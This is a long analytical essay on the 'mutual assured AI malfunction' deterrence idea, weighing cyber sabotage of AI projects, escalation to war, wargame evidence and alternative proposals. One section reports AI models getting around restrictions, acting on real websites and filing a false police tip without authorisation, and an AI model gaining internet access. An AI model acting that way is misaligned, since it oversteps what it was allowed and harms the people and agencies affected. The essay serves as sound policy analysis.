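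Retaliation was fairly uncommon too. In the Cato data, 89 of the 272 operations (33%) drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor. Persistence theorists would expect this pattern of frequent exploitation within limits, but so would some believers in deterrence. Nye quotes Jon Lindsay's view that deterrence works where states need it most and usually fails elsewhere. If so, there would also be many small attacks and no devastating ones. The data, which leave out operations that stayed secret and attacks that threats prevented, cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

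The low rate of concessions is evidence against the idea that mild sabotage will persuade a racer to stop. It is weaker evidence about whether sabotage can delay a project, because delay does not require the victim's consent. *Cyber Strategy* also found that concessions tend to follow only the costlier and more complex degradation attacks, which would include serious sabotage of an AI project.

### What surveys and wargames add

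People seem to treat cyberattacks as less serious than other attacks that do the same damage. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran survey experiments that varied how an enemy attacked the United States but kept the effects the same. Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against cyberattacks. Schneider had earlier found similar restraint among officials and experts who took part in wargames at the US Naval War College. They usually launched cyberattacks only after a conventional war had begun, and were reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force.

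Jensen and Valeriano (2019), *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, also used simulations and surveys and concluded that cyber operations can give leaders a way to respond without military force. A later experimental wargame by Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024), *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*, supports that conclusion. However, the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* casts doubt on whether the conclusion holds once two states are close to war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the same kind of operation can relieve pressure in one situation and set off a conflict in another.

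If the firebreak is real, it makes the threat of cyber sabotage more believable but less frightening. The earlier table of attacks included an open cyberattack with a 50% chance of success and a 10% risk of war. Beijing would carry it out if war would be less than 4.5 times as bad for it as success would be good, and the threat would deter Washington if Washington's equivalent ratio were above 3.75. If the risk of war falls to 2%, Beijing's limit rises to 24.5, so it would attack in many more circumstances, but Washington's ratio would have to be above 20 for it to be deterred. The likely result is more sabotage and less deterrence, which is close to what persistence theory predicts.

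### Volt Typhoon and access held in reserve

Persistence theory has trouble explaining Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft exposed in May 2023. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with important US military bases. In February 2024 American agencies said it had been inside some networks for at least five years. Partly because many of its targets had little value for spying, the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. China denies involvement.

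States have to prepare such attacks long before they need them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how this preparation could make a crisis between the United States and China more dangerous. A victim who finds an intruder often cannot tell whether the aim is espionage or sabotage, and so may mistake contingency preparations for the start of a war.

The Volt Typhoon intrusions support MAIM because they show that China can keep access to important American systems for years without using it. A 10% monthly chance of discovery would have made five years of access almost impossible, so the real chance must have been much lower in those networks. China may find it harder to keep access to AI laboratories, but perhaps not to the power companies they depend on.

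It is less clear that the access deterred anyone. Volt Typhoon's hackers tried to stay hidden, which makes no sense if their main aim was to make a threat. The access may have begun to serve as a threat after it was exposed. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the hacking to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as a warning, but Washington is not known to have changed its policy on Taiwan because of it. By the time of the meeting, American companies and agencies had been hunting for the intruders for more than a year.

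The United States has faced the same difficulty in threatening Russia. After the New York Times reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed code in Russia's power grid, War on the Rocks questioned whether this worked as a signal. The code showed that the hackers could reach the grid, but not that a president would black out part of a nuclear-armed country. For a threat against an AI project to work, Beijing would have to convince Washington that it could carry out the threat and that it would.

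### Whether attribution and vague red lines matter

Nye's account gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because they are describing deterrence by denial, which works without attribution.

But denial has to work nearly every time (the threshold given earlier was 86%) unless the saboteur also threatens wider punishment. An anonymous saboteur would find it hard to explain what that punishment was for or to promise to end it. If sabotage looked like a series of technical faults, the developer might hire more engineers instead of stopping.

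Misattribution could also make MAIM less safe. Nye warns that a third party might disguise an attack as someone else's to draw a government into a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might consider preventive war if they could neither steal nor disrupt their rivals' models. Such a state could gain by sabotaging an American laboratory and letting Washington blame Beijing.

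Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague red lines by pointing out that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. The contrast with Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons, helps their case. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. But Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces, which gave Russia a motive for attacking its grid that Russia and China have not had for attacking the US grid.

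The grid's survival is weak evidence that vague threats work, because a peacetime blackout would bring a rival little benefit and the grid would probably have survived without deterrence. Suppose the chance of no major attack so far was 99% if vague threats work and 90% if they do not. Someone who began with even odds that they work should then raise that estimate from 50% to about 52%. Volt Typhoon also shows that whatever protects the grid has not kept intruders out.

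The comparison has two further problems for MAIM. First, China is easy to deter from blacking out American cities in peacetime because it would gain little, but AI companies and their governments expect enormous gains from better models, so deterring them with a vague threat would be much harder. Second, if vague threats of retaliation do protect the American grid, they could protect American datacentres too, and the example would then be better evidence that Washington can deter sabotage than that Beijing can deter racing.

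### How AI hackers change the balance

Most of this evidence comes from human hackers, and AI has since become much better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. The programme, called Project Glasswing, let them use the model to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

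That difference affects who benefits. Finding a flaw helps both sides, because a defender can repair it and an attacker can use it. Exploiting one mainly helps attackers, although defenders also use exploits to decide which repairs are urgent. If AI speeds up exploitation more than discovery, the danger is greatest for organisations that are slow to repair known flaws. Water and power companies are often slow because they cannot easily switch off their equipment. An AI laboratory can move faster and has access to the best tools.

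AI could also weaken Gartzke and Lindsay's argument about secrecy. A state loses less by revealing a cyberweapon if AI can quickly build another. In the earlier example, Beijing could reveal one of its five methods, replace it within weeks and repeat the demonstration whenever Washington doubted its capability. But AI used for defence could find and block several of those methods at once. A Lawfare review of Lindsay's book on secret statecraft quotes his argument that technology which helps spies can help the people hunting them just as much.

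Access to a laboratory also becomes more valuable, because a thief who copies a model that is good at hacking can use it for the next break-in. That gives states another reason to prefer theft to sabotage, as persistence theory predicts. It also gives laboratories a strong reason to improve their security, even where MAIM's supporters would prefer them to stay exposed.

The country with the best AI will usually get these tools first. If the American lead of seven or eight months extends to hacking, China would be trying to break into laboratories defended by models better than its own. Its chance of sabotaging them could fall as American AI improved, so a threat that was believable early in the race might no longer be believable by the time an intelligence recursion began. China would then have a reason to use its access early, before it was sure that the American project was dangerous.

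## How sabotage could escalate to war

If China used its access to an American laboratory early, the immediate result would probably be a ruined training run. War would take several more decisions, and a government could stop at each of them.

### Retaliation in kind

In the earlier table of attacks, an open cyberattack had a 10% risk of leading to war. The steps below illustrate one way to arrive at that figure. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

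| Step | Chance | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington blames Beijing | 80% | It takes the damage for a fault |
| Washington damages a Chinese AI project in return | 50% | It settles for repairs, sanctions or a protest |
| Beijing hits back harder | 50% | It treats the two attacks as even |
| The exchange grows into a war | 50% | The two sides agree to stop |

Halving the chance of any one step between an attack and war halves the risk that the attack leads to war. But the total risk grows with each attack. Five attacks that each carry a 10% risk have a 41% chance of causing at least one war.

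Only a third of the past cyber operations in the Cato data drew a cyber response, which suggests that Washington might be less likely to retaliate than assumed in the table. But most of those operations did little harm. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to make strategic effects easier to achieve, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts that has so far limited such attacks. A government that tolerated small intrusions might not tolerate the loss of its most important AI project.

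The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* should help the two sides stop partway, but only if they interpret each step the same way. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Cyberattacks are harder to interpret than movements of ships and aircraft, so a response that Washington considered proportionate could easily look to Beijing like the start of a larger attack.

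### A rush before the window closes

A state may attack early because it expects sabotage to stop working before it can be sure that its rival's project is dangerous. The victim then has to decide whether the attack was a single strike on one project or the start of a war.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem that Fearon described.

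The earlier payoffs show how a state can be led to attack a harmless project because it will soon lose the chance to stop it. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that an American project is dangerous, and thinks a dangerous one would end China as a great power (a payoff of 10). Tolerating a harmless project has a payoff of 60. A cyberattack now has a 50% chance of success and a 10% risk of war, for an expected payoff of about 38. If Beijing waits until it knows whether the project is dangerous but can then do nothing, its expected payoff is 35, so attacking now has the higher expected payoff.

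Beijing would do better to wait if a later attack still had at least a 21% chance of success. Even with the window about to close, it would wait if it thought a dangerous project was only as bad as yielding in the chicken examples. A longer window or a less frightened government could therefore prevent a rushed attack. The benefit of a longer window is a good argument for keeping AI projects vulnerable, as Hendrycks and his co-authors want.

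Fear can also build on itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. If Washington expected an early attack, it might speed up its project or disable the computers of Chinese hackers, which would leave Beijing even less time to act.

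*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more reassuring. It argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily against a modern army that adapts, and that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers accept this. Under the payoffs above, such policymakers would see a rival's success as only a setback and have no reason to rush. The argument gives little reassurance about leaders who disagree with it.

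### Mistaken alarms

In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and had come close to boarding it, because an intelligence report written with the help of AI wrongly stated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes CNN's account to four anonymous sources. American forces in the region were already fighting in the war with Iran at the time.

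Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo, and that officials discovered the error shortly before the operation. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) quotes the judgement that the intelligence report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since Beijing could have responded to a boarding with a protest. But officials caught the error only at one of the last checks.

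A mistake about an AI project could be harder to catch than one about a ship's cargo. Officials can trace the cargo or look inside the containers, but they cannot inspect a foreign laboratory's unreleased model. A government that thought it was running out of time to act might also skip the final check of its evidence. Intelligence agencies looking for signs of recursive AI self-improvement will probably use AI to sort through the evidence, which could introduce the same kind of error.

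### Intrusions that nobody ordered

A state could also mistake an AI system's unauthorised behaviour for an attack by the government of the country where it was built. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

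In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police objected that the incident took two months to detect and report, according to Fortune. OpenAI had a related problem in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

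American agencies could ask Anthropic what had happened and had little reason to suspect a hostile government. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its engineers would have seen an American company's software getting around a restriction, which is also how sabotage might begin.

If an accident and a deliberate intrusion would leave the same traces in computer logs, Beijing would have to rely on its prior beliefs to judge which had occurred. It would put the chance that an incident was deliberate at about 9% if it expected ten accidents for every deliberate intrusion, and at 50% if it expected equal numbers of each. A government that expects more sabotage is therefore more likely to judge an incident deliberate, even when the logs are the same.

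Washington could truthfully reply that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but it would say the same if someone had. The company could offer its records as proof, though they might reveal how its models work. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to open in September could help them resolve such a case, but only after the company had noticed it. OpenAI can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but in Philadelphia, most of two months could have passed before anyone knew that an order was needed.

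### Whom officials blamed in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how American officials might respond to this kind of uncertainty. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises with 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

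Participants first learned of a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed:

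| Suspected culprit | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI agent acting alone | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

Participants thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also pushed them towards more aggressive responses. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating datacentres that might be compromised. Starting with those would give investigators time to find the culprit before anyone attacked the wrong country.

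*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a second exercise, which was more directly about the race. Participants learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support.

Participants who believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Their views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

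These exercises are better at revealing problems than at measuring how likely a war is. RAND's researchers designed the cyberattack scenario around an unknown culprit, so the focus on blame is unsurprising. Everyone also played the American side, so nobody had to respond as Beijing. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, and RAND also has a two-player game, Breakwater, from April 2026. A game with opposing players is better suited to studying escalation because each player has to interpret the other's actions.

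### Attacks that reach the power supply or nuclear command

Sabotage could become much more serious if it damaged something other than the AI project. A saboteur who could not get into a datacentre's computers might attack the power station or substation that supplies it. If that equipment also supplied a city, the blackout could kill hospital patients, and if it supplied a military base, commanders might think an invasion or a nuclear strike was coming. If the target were American, Washington would be responding to an attack on critical infrastructure, and its generals have kept open the option of a nuclear response to such attacks.

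The proposal to build datacentres far from cities would help most here. If a remote datacentre had its own power plant, a saboteur could attack the plant without cutting off anyone else's power. However, many existing datacentres share a grid with their neighbours, and moving them would take years.

Sabotage could also affect nuclear command, though less directly. Armed forces use commercial AI models and cloud services, and a saboteur may not know which of them a particular datacentre supports. If an attack cut off intelligence or corrupted a model that analysts relied on, commanders might suspect an attempt to blind them before a first strike. They could put their nuclear forces on higher alert, and the other side might see this and do the same. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might bring a nuclear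 response.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that such a crisis would be more dangerous if AI could find nuclear weapons and speed up military decisions. A state might feel pressure to launch its weapons before losing them, and leaders would have less opportunity to call each other on a hotline.

States can best prevent this escalation before the attack, by keeping nuclear command separate from commercial AI and making sure that rivals know it. There is no public evidence that American or Chinese launch systems depend on the datacentres that train frontier models. But separation does not protect a network from direct attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that American agencies had spent billions on military AI, including tests of whether hostile AI could crack military networks and nuclear codes. The agencies had done little of that work with models as capable as Anthropic's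 Mythos in mind.

Arms control helps less than it once did. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026), and it never included China.

### Hardening that leaves only missiles

Better security could prevent covert sabotage but make war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect frontier AI projects to become much harder to hack, partly because developers could use many AI systems to find and fix flaws. Stronger physical security and surveillance would also make covert sabotage harder. If a rival still felt it had to stop a project, missile strikes might be its only remaining option. It might then fire at the wrong datacentre, perhaps because the developer had started hiding its most advanced work.

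The payoffs used earlier show when this would happen. Suppose better defences cut the chance of success from 20% to 2% for covert sabotage and from 50% to 5% for an open cyberattack, but do not stop missiles. The table gives Beijing's best choice, with the risk of war in brackets.

| How Beijing sees the American project | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| A setback | Covert sabotage (1%) | No attack (0%) |
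| As bad as yielding in the chicken examples | Open cyberattack (10%) | Covert sabotage (1%) |
| The end of China as a great power | Open cyberattack (10%) | Missile strikes (60%) |

Better security against sabotage makes war less likely if Beijing is moderately worried, but much more likely if it is desperate. Washington would have to know how frightened Beijing was to predict which effect better security would have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a single frightened state without covert options could make the situation unstable, even if other states still had them.

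Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. They see this as a reason to limit hardening, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it as a reason to doubt that deterrence will stay stable. The second view is stronger because laboratories have other reasons to improve their defences, so security will probably get better whether or not anyone is preparing for a race to superintelligence.

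A missile strike need not lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan, and the fighting between the two nuclear powers ended within days. But neither country was trying to destroy a technology that the other thought its survival depended on. A country that believed it was losing such a technology would find it harder to accept the damage and stop fighting.

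### Whether the doctrine or the race creates the danger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND warn that a doctrine of sabotage could lead to premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but argue that the race to superintelligence causes the problem. In their view, rational states that do not cooperate cannot avoid escalation as one of them approaches superintelligence. They expect the proposal's stabilising measures, such as agreed escalation ladders and dialogue about red lines, to reduce the danger.

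History partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because states sabotaged and bombed weapons programmes long before anyone proposed MAIM. Israel's record shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a doctrine. After Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared that it would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Israel later attacked Syria and Iran, but it had bombed Osirak before announcing this policy and might have carried out the later attacks without it.

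The Two Moonshots exercise also gives their argument some support, because belief in a lasting advantage made participants more aggressive without any doctrine of sabotage. But a doctrine based on the same belief could add to the danger by spreading that belief to more officials and making them readier to interpret accidents as attacks, as in the example of the Chinese ministry.

Even if the race is the main cause of the danger, the doctrine could make it worse. If a race alone carried a 10% risk of war and adding the doctrine raised the risk to 15%, Hendrycks and Khoja would be right about the main cause but wrong about the remedy. If the doctrine lowered the risk to 6%, they would be right about both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

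The doctrine also combines threats of sabotage with measures that governments could adopt without them. Washington and Beijing could, for example, discuss dangerous developments and build datacentres in remote places. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that inspections still need the leverage of a threat.

A randomised wargame could help test these claims. Researchers could give American and Chinese teams the same AI race and the same unexplained failure of a training run, but vary whether each session included threats, stabilising measures, both or neither. The researchers would record whom the teams blamed, whether they attacked and how far the conflict escalated.

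If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, teams with both the threats and the measures should escalate less than teams with neither. If the critics are right, adding threats should make escalation worse even when the measures are in place. If the measures worked equally well with or without threats, the threats would be unnecessary, at least once states had agreed to the measures. To reliably detect a fall in the share of sessions ending in war from 40% to 20%, each group would need about 80 sessions, or more than 300 in all. This would be a large project, but comparable in scale to RAND's existing series.

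Real events could also provide evidence. If a government publicly adopted a doctrine of sabotage while AI progress continued at a steady pace, a subsequent jump in attacks on laboratories, or in accusations after unexplained failures, would support the critics. If attacks instead increased with the pace of AI progress, whether or not governments had such a doctrine, Hendrycks and Khoja's explanation would be more plausible. However, a government might have adopted the doctrine because it already expected a conflict, so researchers would need records of what its officials believed beforehand.

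## What critics propose in place of threats

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frightened states will consider sabotaging each other whether or not sabotage becomes a doctrine. If so, dropping the threats would not remove the fear, so their critics need another way to reduce it. The critics disagree about what causes the fear, and therefore about which payoffs to change.

### Promising not to attack

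Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. In effect, it treats attacks on AI projects as a stag hunt, in which each country would leave the other's projects alone if it could count on the other to do the same. For example, if we reuse the earlier stag hunt payoffs with attacking in place of racing, each country gets 60 if neither attacks, 50 if it attacks alone, 10 if only its rival attacks and 20 if both do.

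With those payoffs, a country should hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will too. If better protection made any attack worth 5 less to the attacker, 25% would be enough. If it made any attack worth 10 less, neither country would gain by attacking, even if it expected to be attacked. Promises can also help by making each country more confident that its rival will hold back.

Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities to dominate other countries, so that Beijing would have less reason to see American success as its own defeat. Mazarr accepts that promises are not enough when the two countries trust each other so little. He sees the promises as a basis for further steps, such as working together to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

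Better intelligence would reduce the fear of a surprise. Mazarr wants the United States to know which Chinese capabilities are advancing fastest and to be able to work out who was behind an attack. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Belief in such an advantage made participants more aggressive, so a convincing assessment might have calmed them if it ruled the advantage out, but would have made them more aggressive if it confirmed it.

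The United States would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. This is hard to combine with reassurance, because Beijing can't easily distinguish an effort to stay level from an effort to win. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mazarr's RAND colleague Karl Mueller warns that foreign governments will nearly always find something in America's conduct to confirm their suspicions, and that American restraint might not change their minds much.

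Resilience is the most important part of the plan. Developers would hide, disperse and harden their AI projects and keep spare capacity, while the rest of society improved its cybersecurity and practised keeping services running after damage. Mazarr thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. In his account, mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, not because each side constantly threatened to do so.

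Resilience would also help against a series of separate harms from increasingly capable AI, which Mazarr considers more likely than a sudden shift in power. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, for example, or a model might cause damage on its own. Bombing a rival's datacentres would do little about most of these harms.

The plan works only if Beijing makes a similar promise and believes the American one. It would be weakest if superintelligence arrived suddenly, since the winner could then break its promise with little fear of the consequences. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly promised to leave the other's AI projects alone. The dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September are the closest they have come.

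### Making a lost race survivable

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, needs much less from Beijing. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The goal is for the United States to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options as possible for later, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

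In the payoff table, being able to withstand a rival's breakthrough raises S, and being able to withstand an attack raises P. The table below shows how each would change Washington's critical risk in chicken if resilience were worth 20.

| What the United States can withstand | T | R | S | P | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 57% |
| A rival's breakthrough | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 29% |
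| An attack | 70 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 80% |
| Both | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Hardening datacentres alone would make Washington bolder. Defences against a rival's weapons would have a calming effect, because they make coming second in the AI race less frightening.

Rideout could make a bigger difference in a prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs of 70, 60, 30 and 35, Washington should race if Beijing does, because it gets 35 by racing and 30 by holding back. If rideout raised those two payoffs to 45 and 50, Washington would do better to hold back, and would get 50 instead of the original 35. Beijing would still get 70, so this would appeal only to a government that cared more about its own safety than about finishing first.

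American resilience does not directly raise China's S, so it would not reassure a Chinese government that feared American success. It might do more to prevent the attack that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, by a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI. If Washington built AGI first but could tolerate a Chinese AGI, it would have less reason to use force to prevent one.

The strategy could fail if a rival's AI improved faster than the United States could develop counters, as it might during an intelligence recursion. It would also offer little protection if the rival lost control of a superintelligence. Cost is another problem. Mueller points out in his chapter of the 2025 collection that a country pays for most defences up front, and that an attacker can pick whichever weak point is left. Jackson is more hopeful about the cost in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*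 (2026). In Jackson's scenarios, AI accidents are routine, and even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive advantage.

No government has announced a Rideout strategy, but some are doing parts of it for their own reasons. The American plan for high-security military datacentres would fit the strategy, as would the UAE's decision after Iran's attacks to spread out its largest AI project.

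### Reaching AGI sooner

In her chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the years before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it or what they intend. This is a severe case of what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Kreps compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

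On this view, rivals may have compatible interests and still end up in conflict because they misread each other's payoffs. Kreps thinks faster AI development could help by shortening the period of confusion. AGI could then reduce misreading by forecasting, for instance, how a blockade would affect each country or whether sanctions would backfire. Governments and companies would build their own simulations using shared methods, so that rivals might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

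Suppose that uncertainty about AI creates a 2% risk of war each year. The total risk is then about 33% over 20 years, but only about 10% over five. Shortening the period of uncertainty from 20 years to five would reduce the total risk as long as hurrying did not push the yearly risk above roughly 8%.

In another chapter, Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because racing companies cut corners. He observes that developers sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported external tests lasting days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

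The commitment problem is a harder objection to answer because it would apply even if every company tested its models carefully and published the results. Faster development would shift power more quickly, and a government that clearly saw its rival's breakthrough might only learn how little time it had left to act.

Kreps's case also depends on two assumptions that have become less plausible. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying could cut short a long period of danger. If only three years remain, a 2% annual risk adds up to about 6%, and there is much less to gain by hurrying. She also assumed that outsiders could follow progress through published tests and visible computing power, but this became harder in 2026.

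Kreps's proposal depends on Beijing being about as open as Washington. She acknowledges that this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. She suggests proceeding in small, verifiable steps. The Trump administration favours fast development, but its stated aim is to win, and it has not proposed shared simulations with China.

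### Agreements backed by sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja don't regard threats as a permanent solution either. They hope that MAIM can hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states move to a system they can verify. MAIM would need no treaty at first. Later, states would check where advanced chips were and use AI to help inspect datacentres. They would keep sabotage in reserve for anyone who cheated. Hendrycks and Khoja describe these tools as the "scaffolding" for agreements that states can enforce.

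They reason that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect a violation and stop it. This worry is sensible in a prisoner's dilemma, but an effective threat lowers the payoff from cheating below R, the payoff each side gets when both cooperate. The agreement also strengthens the threat, because a state loses less by halting if its rival halts too.

Mazarr also wants transparency and restraint, but the two camps would have governments do incompatible things, so they disagree about more than what should come first.

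| | Hendrycks and Khoja | Mazarr |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI projects | Threaten them, to enforce limits | Promise not to make them |
| Datacentres | Leave them exposed to a rival state | Hide, disperse and harden them |
| AI development | Prevent the most dangerous kinds | Keep investing to stay level |

A conditional promise could settle the first disagreement. Each state would promise not to sabotage projects open to inspection but keep the threat for all others. The disagreement over hardening would remain, because every improvement in the defences Mazarr proposes would make cheating harder to punish. The disagreement over whether to limit AI at all would also remain. On that question, Hendrycks and Khoja are closer to their critics at MIRI, who also want states to enforce a limit but would set it much earlier.

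An agreement backed by sabotage requires China to accept inspectors and leave its own projects vulnerable. It could fail the first time anyone carried out the threat, because a country whose datacentres had just been attacked might shut inspectors out, as Iran did after strikes on its nuclear sites.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the 2025 collection, suggest a gentler penalty. They doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI, because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes and inspectors would see too many secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable. Members could charge governments more, and outsiders would lose access to profitable markets. This would reward restraint without threatening datacentres, but a state that thinks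 the winner takes everything would probably value superintelligence more than any market.

Neither arrangement exists. Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI makes American consent to foreign inspectors look remote.

### What Chinese scholars propose

Two Chinese publications from 2026 discuss how to keep the AI rivalry under control, and neither mentions the sabotage proposal. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao Qian, 2026) is a *Foreign Policy* article by the centre's deputy director. Other Chinese scholars or officials may have responded to the proposal elsewhere, but these two publications start from a different view of the race than the proposal does.

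Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategy documents do not explicitly mention AGI. Lu says the United States concentrates on making models more powerful, while China treats AI as basic infrastructure to spread through the economy. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai similarly notes that Western debates focus more on existential risks from superintelligence. If Beijing's leaders think as Lu describes, they would probably see an American superintelligence as only a setback and would not run much risk of war to stop it.

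Qi Haotian of Peking University is less reassuring, arguing in an essay in the same collection that neither country will make concessions over military AI. He says this is not a security dilemma, because each side wants more than safety and is trying to change the situation in its own favour. If Qi is right, the clearer picture that Kreps hopes for would not end the rivalry. In an earlier article, *超越二元论* (2025), he also rejected the idea that AI relations between countries are simply competitive or cooperative. He sorted them into four types, including joint development and outright confrontation, according to how high the risk is and how easily states can identify it.

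Qi proposes a deliberately narrow use for a communication channel between the two governments. They would establish whether a dangerous AI failure was real, how far it had spread and whether someone had disguised it, and leave blame until later. Each would fill in a short standard form with the time of the incident, the sectors affected, its confidence about the cause and the steps it had taken to contain the damage. This might have prevented some of the confusion over blame in RAND's cyberattack exercise. But it relies on honest answers, and a government that had carried out sabotage would have a strong reason to report it as a fault.

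Another contributor, Dong Ting of Tsinghua, makes a similar case for giving leaders more time, though about AI-generated disinformation. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took nearly 12 hours to decode a crucial letter from Khrushchev. The hotline the superpowers set up the following year resolved none of their disputes, but Dong argues that in later crises it gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react.

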